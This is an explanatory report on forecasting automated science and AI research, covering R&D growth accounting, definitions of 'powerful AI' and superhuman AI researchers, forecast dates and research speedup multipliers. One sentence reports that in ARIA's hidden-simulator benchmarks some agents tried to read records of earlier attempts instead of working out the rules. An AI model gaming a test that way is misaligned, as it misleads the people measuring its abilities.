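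This comparison is only partly reassuring, because 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. On the other hand, the engineers were estimating their own productivity, and research needs more than labour. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

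The loop could still stop if computing power for experiments runs short, AI uses up the easier improvements, or further progress depends on new data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past technologies have had feedback loops too, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving much more slowly at messier work. A self-sustaining loop in AI research would then produce remarkable software and proofs but have less effect on the kidney project. In that case, automated AI research would be a poor proxy for automated science in forecasts.

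### The growth-accounting objection

Erdil and Barnett disagree with the emphasis on research. They accept that AI used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same technology would be worth more doing ordinary work, because R&D has contributed much less to growth than people assume.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity accounted for around 0.8 percentage points of that. Official US estimates attribute only 0.2 points to privately financed R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens, whom Erdil and Barnett cite, attribute a quarter of total factor productivity growth to public R&D, which adds another 0.2 points. R&D therefore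 explains 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%.

About half of the growth in labour productivity came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing techniques explain much of the rest. Capital investment in the United States is also much larger than private R&D, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion. Erdil and Barnett also think that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs.

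One reply is that these figures understate the value of R&D because of spillovers, the benefits that an invention brings to people who didn't pay for it. If a company captures only a small part of the value of its research, its spending is a poor measure of what the research is worth to everybody. Erdil and Barnett find this plausible but think the effect is too small. They calculate from Bloom and colleagues' estimates that, even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in R&D would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

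That comparison is fair if AI can increase both by the same percentage, but labour is a far larger input. Erdil and Barnett estimate that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, and that labour's effect on output is probably about five times that of R&D. By those figures, an extra dollar spent on research would eventually add roughly four times as much output as a dollar spent on ordinary labour. The calculation is crude, since R&D also needs equipment, but it suggests that a limited supply of AI workers would be better used for research.

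Trammell and Korinek estimate the size of this difference. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. Using them for research would double research effort, which would eventually improve technology by about 26% if λ/β is one third. Adding 10 million workers to the global workforce of over three billion would instead raise output by about 0.2%.

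Erdil and Barnett seem right about an economy with enough AI to do everything, but the case for research is stronger while AI workers are scarce. Even then, companies might not use them for research. Spillovers from research benefit society but don't add to the profits of the company that pays for it, so AI companies may earn more by selling systems that do office work.

Another objection to the 20% figure is that it measures output, which leaves out much of what people want from science. If the kidney project succeeded, patients would live longer and spend less time on dialysis, but measured output per hour might hardly change, or might even fall if they lived on in retirement and needed more care. Productivity figures also mostly miss the two extra years of life expectancy each decade, which many people would prefer to a higher income. But medical research accounts for only part of that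 gain, and growth accounting was never meant to measure life expectancy.

Research can also have more strategic value than its effect on output would suggest. A country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons might gain far more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the second country grew faster. Competition could then push governments to automate that research first. This helps explain why a forecaster might care about automated science before it shows up in economic growth. But research alone wouldn't be enough here either, because a country with an excellent design for a chip or a missile would still need factories to make it. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up technology mainly by automating work like manufacturing.

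## Powerful AI and the Nobel-level standard

Amodei defined powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype, and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another name for powerful AI. His definition has six parts.

| Property | What the system can do | What it concerns |
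|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Outdo a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Ability |
| Interfaces | Do anything a person can do when working remotely, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and do it better than the most capable humans | Ability |
| Long tasks | Work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Autonomy |
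| Physical tools | Control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, without having a body | Ability |
| Copies and speed | Run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Number and speed |
| Cooperation | Have its copies work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do | Number, and some autonomy |

Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further off, but that there was a very strong chance it would come in the next few years.

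Powerful AI differs slightly from PASTA as a milestone. It has to be able to write extremely good novels, which science does not need, but it does not have to make science faster. Amodei also allows people to keep doing the bench work while the AI tells them which experiments to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. On a strict reading, an AI that relied on people in this way would not count as PASTA, so powerful AI could arrive first.

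The number and speed of the copies would be fairly easy to check, but the Nobel standard is much vaguer. Laureates win for particular discoveries, usually in one field, and nobody knows how smart a person has to be to make them. An AI might prove theorems that no laureate could prove and still choose poor experiments.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei does not expect powerful AI to transform the world overnight. Economists use the term "marginal returns" for how much a little more labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence this way too, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

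Amodei describes several limits on how much powerful AI can help. One is the speed of the physical world, since cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. Another is missing data. The protein measurements he used to collect, for example, often didn't show which type of cell a protein had come from. Some systems are also intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, also slow progress. The last limit is the laws of physics, which he treats as absolute.

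Amodei expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less so later, because AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build instruments that collect better data. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed ceiling on research speed, but it leaves open how quickly the limits would loosen.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

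Amodei attempts a numerical estimate for biology. He thinks a few major discoveries, mostly techniques for measuring or altering living things precisely, drive more than half of progress in the field. Biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, and he guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. At ten a year, five to ten years would yield discoveries that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years.

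The estimate of 50 to 100 years of progress holds only if the rest of biology speeds up too. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while nothing else speeds up. If the two halves add together, biology goes 5.5 times as fast, which gives about 28 to 55 years of progress. If the other half has to follow each discovery in sequence, biology goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei assumes that everything else "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, and the AI he describes would help with that work as well. But the follow-up work involves most of the experiments on cells and mice and most of the studies in patients.

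The evidence for the tenfold rate is mixed. Amodei observes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than random search. But a first success also brings a scientist money, equipment and good students, which make a second more likely. Accidents also play a part. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) describes how an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film, which led to the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. It still took skill to recognize the film's value.

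Amodei also points out that successful projects are often cheap ones that people did not think promising at first. He takes this to mean that ingenuity matters more than resources. It could equally mean that even good scientists can't tell which ideas will work, so progress depends on trying many of them in the laboratory. He adds that a lack of support from other scientists has delayed many discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines. In his own terms, that lack of support is a human constraint, so it isn't evidence that more intelligence would have helped.

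His main example of a discovery that could have come sooner is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He writes that biologists knew about it from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. But when researchers noticed the unusual repeated DNA in 1987, they did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups found that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses, and a 2007 experiment confirmed that these sequences gave bacteria immunity. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the gene-cutting tool in 2012. The delay between understanding the system and repurposing it was about five years.

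The earlier delay might still support Amodei's argument. Researchers found the link to viruses by comparing DNA sequences on a computer, and a better searcher might have found it sooner. But nobody could have found it before laboratories had sequenced the right viruses, so data was a limit here as well.

Large numbers of AI researchers would help less if they got in each other's way. In the 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one that people take. They would be equivalent to 500 million researchers, about 50 times as many as the world has now. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1 in the idea production function), that is far more than a tenfold increase in the rate requires. If λ is 0.5, the rate rises only about sevenfold, even before ideas get harder to find. The AI would then have to make up the difference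 by being better than human researchers.

Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least 100 times the normal speed, but experiments need a minimum number of rounds, and a single year is too short for them.

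Clinical trials would have to get faster too. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge study to distinguish the benefit from chance. Treatments that work very well are approved much faster, and he notes that the COVID mRNA vaccines took nine months. He thinks that roughly one year per drug is achievable.

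That seems plausible for a fast-spreading infection, because a trial soon has enough cases. A kidney trial would still take a long time, however good the drug was, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign such as a blood test. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes that better animal, cell or computer models will shorten the wait. A tenfold increase in new techniques looks possible, but it is much less clear that medicine would speed up by the same factor.

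### Beyond the level of top humans

Some readers think the estimate is far too low. Amodei seems to assume that for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, the world will have millions of AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest people, and nothing better. His critics see no reason for progress to stop there. AIs could become much smarter, faster and more numerous, and could then put more thought into a single bottleneck than civilisation has put into any subject so far. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Amodei's 2026 essay considers only modest gains in capability and then implicitly treats further advances as mostly over.

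Amodei had already addressed this point in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. He expects AI to keep getting smarter while other factors increasingly determine the speed of science.

This is coherent, since experiments would still take time. However, his biology estimate relies on high returns to intelligence up to the Nobel level, and he doesn't explain why they should drop off soon after that. He also believes that intelligence can find ways around the other limits, and presumably more intelligence would find them faster. The question has become harder to ignore because Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. These objections make his forecast of what happens after powerful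 AI arrives much less secure, though they don't affect when it arrives.

### Winning a Nobel Prize

Amodei's standard concerns what an AI can do, while Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, set one based on what an AI has produced. In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016), he proposed building an AI that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries in biomedical science. In 2021, he extended the goal to major scientific discoveries in general, set a target date of 2050, and called it the Nobel Turing Challenge.

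The system has to do research largely on its own and make discoveries at scale. It also has to choose its topics strategically and explain the value, methods and reasoning behind its findings. The prize is only a symbol of the level he has in mind, and a single discovery would not be enough. He would consider the challenge met in practice when the Nobel committee has to worry about whether a potential winner is a person or a machine.

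An AI might reach this standard without being a genius. Kitano wants it to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, without first judging which are important, expecting a few to be major discoveries. He acknowledges the objection that asking the right question matters more than brute force, but replies that AI researchers once said the same about chess and massive computation proved them wrong.

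The analogy has problems, several of which he lists himself. Go has a finite number of positions, whereas the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. Scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing a hypothesis can require a slow and expensive experiment. He proposes starting with hypotheses about how molecules interact in living things. That makes the search more manageable, but it also means people have chosen the type of question.

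### Rediscovering general relativity

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes testing an AI by training it on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he says. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes a version with a cutoff of 1911.

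These dates may give the AI too much of the answer. General relativity grew out of the equivalence principle, the idea that a person in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Einstein published the principle in 1907, so it could be in the training data. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), he identifies the equivalence principle as Einstein's creative leap. An AI with a 1910 cutoff would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein years, but testing whether an AI can make the leap itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

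Researchers can't test a current model simply by asking it to pretend that it is 1910. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a fairly small OpenAI model on pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, by asking which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the names were disguised and the statistics were kept. On relativity it scored 100% even with the names disguised, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. Relativity is therefore a particularly bad choice for testing a model that has read modern physics.

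A fair test would need a model trained only on old text. Far less old text exists, so the model might fail just because it had too little to learn from. The examiners could also give hints without meaning to, because they know which puzzles turned out to matter. One alternative is to invent worlds whose laws are in no textbook. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has built benchmarks like this, in which AI agents have to find the rules of a hidden simulator. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

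Hassabis's test is also far too demanding as a milestone for automated science, because nearly every physicist working in 1910 failed it. He intends it as evidence of AGI, and even for that he would want to see several such inventions.

### Wolf's objection

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, doubts that current methods will lead to any of this. In *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 reply to Amodei, he predicts that they will produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a top student who could usually guess the exam questions, and was shocked to find during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer questions but struggled to challenge what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are producing the same kind of student by training and testing models on questions that already have answers.

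He agrees with Amodei that a few breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but he thinks they come from questioning what everybody believes, as Copernicus did. In June 2025 Fortune reported him illustrating this with Go, saying that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing such a game would be a bigger achievement. Hassabis uses the same comparison and also considers asking the right question the hardest part of science.

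Wolf's essay is already out of date in saying that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites autonomous proofs of open mathematical questions and new formulas in particle physics. These results weaken his main argument less, because people had usually posed the problems. Wolf had also conceded that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. His standard in mathematics is connecting separate fields in a way that opens up a new one.

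Shalyt and colleagues offer a more useful way to judge the results by sorting discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find AI examples of the first two and put a question mark for the third. This is only weak evidence for Wolf's prediction, because new frameworks are rare even for humans, and Shalyt and colleagues attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to people's incentives and practical choices, not to anything inherent in AI.

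Other researchers have started to test question-asking directly. In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a system generated research questions from papers published before a cutoff, and the researchers scored the questions by what the field did over the next five years. This way, no judge has to guess which questions are good. But this scoring also rewards questions that other scientists were about to ask anyway, whereas Wolf wants questions that nobody dares to ask. The system was also not good at spotting contradictions in the literature. When people checked its top 16 candidates, only one was genuine.

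Training models to disagree with the consensus more often would not be enough. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. A model that often rejects the consensus will mostly be wrong, and the experiments that reveal its errors cost money.

Wolf's objection is more serious for a milestone like Hassabis's than for Amodei's biology estimate. CRISPR gene editing, which Wolf also uses as an example of a paradigm shift, did not require anyone to reject an accepted theory. Doudna and Charpentier found a new use for a mechanism that biologists already understood. An AI that systematically looked for new uses of known mechanisms might find others without asking whether everyone was wrong.

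## Steps from an automated coder to an automated AI researcher

PASTA and powerful AI cover most or all of science. A narrower group of milestones covers only AI research and divides its automation into steps, which lets forecasters check the early steps before the last one arrives.

AI research is a natural field to single out because it needs no robots or lab animals and it improves the system that does it. Feedback is also quick, since a programmer can often find out within minutes whether code works. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) concentrates on software because a company can use an improved algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale.

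Even software improvements take time to pay off, because the company has to train a new system with them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work, added this delay to its model in an August 2026 update. The change made very fast progress less likely in the model.

### The definitions

*Takeoff Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. The forecast's first step is the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also defines. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* introduced a less demanding step, the automated coder, and loosened the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI describes its own two steps in *Research acceleration* (2026).

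| Step | What the AI must do | Who chooses the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI's term) | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | People |
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff, using 5% of its computing power | People |
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, on 5% of its computing power | People |
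| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's term) | Work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) | Not specified |
| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 version | Do all the coding, and choose experiments as well as a staff on which everyone matched the best researcher | AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 version | Do the best researcher's job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents | AI |
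| Top-expert-dominating AI | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI |

A superhuman coder has to do much more than an automated coder, despite the similar names. Suppose a company has 200 research engineers. A superhuman coder would let it run 6,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer, which is the raw labour of 180,000 copies of that engineer. An automated coder only has to replace the 200 engineers. A company could therefore have an automated coder well before a superhuman one, so a forecast of when one will arrive is a poor guide to when the other will.

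The December model defines the automated coder by comparing two imaginary companies, one with human coders and no AI, and the other with AI coders and no humans. AI reaches the milestone when both would progress equally fast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) redefines the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

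Real companies have both people and AI, and the two may do better together than either would alone. So a company could reach this milestone without anyone noticing, while its engineers were still employed and useful.

A reader of the project's blog similarly objected that no company faces this choice, and that one that made either cut would probably fall behind its competitors. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the milestone had passed and have no way to settle it. The project replied that it recognised the weakness, but every alternative it had considered seemed worse.

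Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its staff. This would be much easier to check, but a company might pass this test before reaching the milestone. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of AI a day at outside customers' prices. Over 250 working days that is $150,000, a decent salary. At the 90th percentile it was over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI still employs the researchers, and its own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

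### Research taste

In these definitions, a researcher differs from a coder mostly in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means writing the code, running it and watching for problems. Selection means thinking of ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results imply.

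Taste matters because computing power is limited. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Once an automated coder can write the code for 1,000, faster coding gains the company very little, because 900 already have to wait. The company can still gain a lot by choosing the 100 experiments better. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project guess that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher at an AI company. If that is right, replacing median judgement with the best judgement would be worth as much as having four times as many chips for experiments, assuming the company didn't run out of good ideas.

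Taste is also harder to train. A developer can reward an AI for code that passes its tests, but may not know for a year whether a research direction was good. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest exercises whose answers can be checked. An AI could predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or a model whose training data ended six months ago could try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. The second exercise rewards ideas that other researchers were about to have anyway, which was also a weakness of the question-discovery test in the previous section. Predicting experiments looks like the better measure, though it tests only part of the skill because someone else has already chosen the experiment.

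The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, published in 2025, gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. It gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack some skills because nobody had built the right training exercises, and a 30% chance of a deeper scientific obstacle, such as AI needing far more data than people do to learn something new. If there was a gap, the median estimate for people to close it unaided was about four years. With help from superhuman coders, the overall median fell to about four months. Most of the speed in this scenario therefore comes from assuming that very good coders would greatly accelerate the development of research taste in AI, even though they don't need that taste themselves.

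There is now a little direct evidence. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. This is surprising if taste is supposed to be the hard part. The results also led Halstead to think that human-level coding was nearer. But the choices that matter most to a company, such as whether to spend a year on a new kind of model, often don't have answers that testers can check. Halstead also suspected that the bottleneck for the automated coder might be "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether an AI reasons soundly and does what its users want) rather than technical skill.

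The last step in the table, top-expert-dominating AI, is a version of general task parity rather than a research milestone. The December model defines it as AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough", and whether the research steps come first is a separate dispute.

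OpenAI's automated AI researcher is harder to place among these steps because its definition sets no threshold for speed, cost or quality and keeps people in charge. A system that ran good but unremarkable projects for a supervisor might qualify, although it would be well short of a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, a target its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI would also decide whether it had succeeded.

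### The forecast dates

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher in August. These dates were earlier than some of the forecasters' own medians. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters was 2033.

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. The table shows median dates for the automated coder from the AI Futures Project.

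| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The December model's forecast for full coding automation was about three to five years later than its predecessor's, mostly because of corrections to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug in it exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder arrived. The April forecasts moved earlier mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the project expected.

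In the August update, for example, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to engineers being 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as the project estimates from adjusted surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves six months earlier, to November 2027.

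A worse problem for forecasts based on METR's time horizons is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. At an 80% success rate, Kokotajlo's median estimate in April was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. In Lifland's comparison, this disagreement moved the predicted date by only 14 months, because horizons in the model grow faster and faster. The disagreement would matter much more if growth were steadier.

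The newest forecast is far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher can also do all the coding, so the automated coder would have to arrive by then too. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

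The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

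Mowshowitz broadly agrees that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam makes a stronger challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter horizons on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolating METR's trend would imply.

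Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail, and the November forecast depends mostly on Anthropic. Naam and the forecast could both be right if Anthropic is ahead or if AI speeds up research while still failing at long tasks. But if a superhuman AI researcher mainly has to do long, messy tasks, Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date.

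The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption could fail, since OpenAI had already paused some training for safety reasons that summer. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have been tested.

### Which steps current systems have reached

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the research intern step. Its figures reasonably support this, mostly because the definition is modest. From January to July, agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern may have a supervisor, but it is evidence against the agents being more independent than that,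 especially as OpenAI found that they need more steering as tasks get more complex. Even eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in the definition.

An AI classifier sorted the tasks, and these results leave out those whose outcome was unclear. Research often has unclear outcomes, so agents may do worse on the work that OpenAI excluded.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of how much it gets done, so four agents that spend all day on something a person could finish in a morning count as four agent-workdays. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It shows that researchers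 rely heavily on agents, but by itself it isn't evidence for any particular step from an automated coder to an automated AI researcher.

A breakdown by type of work is more useful. Epoch AI has developed a taxonomy of the tasks in AI research, modelled on a standard system for classifying occupations, and OpenAI used it to sort what its agents produce. The taxonomy has six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
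- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and testing models, and keeping the hardware going.
- **Analyse:** experiments, models and other people's work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback and decisions.

An automated coder mainly needs to build, while a superhuman AI researcher also has to decide, design and analyse. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is decent evidence of progress towards an automated coder, and the progress extends a bit beyond writing code.

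High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens OpenAI counted, which are the small pieces of text that a model produces. That fits OpenAI's account of its own practice, in which people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But counting tokens probably understates planning, because choosing between two projects might take a paragraph, while writing the software for one of them might take thousands of lines. The share might therefore hardly change even if agents started making the important decisions.

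Anthropic has tried to measure control more directly. Its R&D Automation Index grades work by how much of it Claude does, and at level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that a company has moved past the intern step, because leading work usually means making some decisions about it. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which might reflect its staff's optimism or count a long stretch of unsupervised coding as leadership. The figure also doesn't show whether the work Claude led was important or routine.

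METR's later 11-week investigation suggests that people still lead the important work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant. McCandlish says in ETV Bharat that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's AI therefore seems to be somewhere between an intern and an automated researcher, and possibly close to an automated coder, though a large speed-up from people and AI working together can't show how well the AI would do alone.

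Kirgis and colleagues tested that more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and left them to do the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

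This is what one would expect from a system that is nearly an automated coder but lacks research taste. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, since the judges knew the problems well and didn't work for the company that made the model. But it covered only two projects, and researchers might be hard on an approach that differs from their own. People also chose the questions, so even a success would not have tested the first phase of Epoch's taxonomy. The unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic in the autumn were newer than Opus 4.8, and nobody has published results from the same test on them.

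## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

The research speedup multiplier is how many times faster research progresses with AI than it would with human researchers alone. If the multiplier is 2, a year of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take two years. People use numbers like this for at least four different things:

- time saved on a task, such as fixing a bug in 30 minutes instead of an hour
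- output per researcher, or how much more a person gets done in a week
- algorithmic progress, or how quickly a company learns to get the same capabilities from less computing power
- overall progress, or how quickly its models improve from better algorithms and more computing power together

The same AI can speed up coding, a researcher's total output, progress in algorithms and progress in models by different amounts. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and AI makes her twice as fast at it. She gets through a third more work overall. If her extra experiments have to wait for chips, the company's progress in algorithms speeds up by less than a third. Its models' progress speeds up by even less, because part of their improvement comes from buying more chips, which her coding doesn't affect.

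Speed multipliers also compound. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, so progress at twice that speed would multiply efficiency by 9 in a year rather than 6, and progress at five times that speed would multiply it by 243.

### The AI 2027 multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier measures algorithmic progress. It is the number of weeks of work without post-2024 AI that would achieve as much as one week with it, while the company's computing power for training stays almost the same. The table shows their values for the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and two later steps. The last column assumes that growth in computing power supplies half of today's progress and continues at its present pace. Overall progress is then (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast as today, where *m* is the multiplier.

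| Step | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 3 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 13 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best human one | 250 times | About 125 times |
| Artificial superintelligence, far better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | About 1,000 times |

A fivefold gain in algorithms is therefore a threefold gain overall. If computing power stopped growing altogether, it would be only 2.5-fold.

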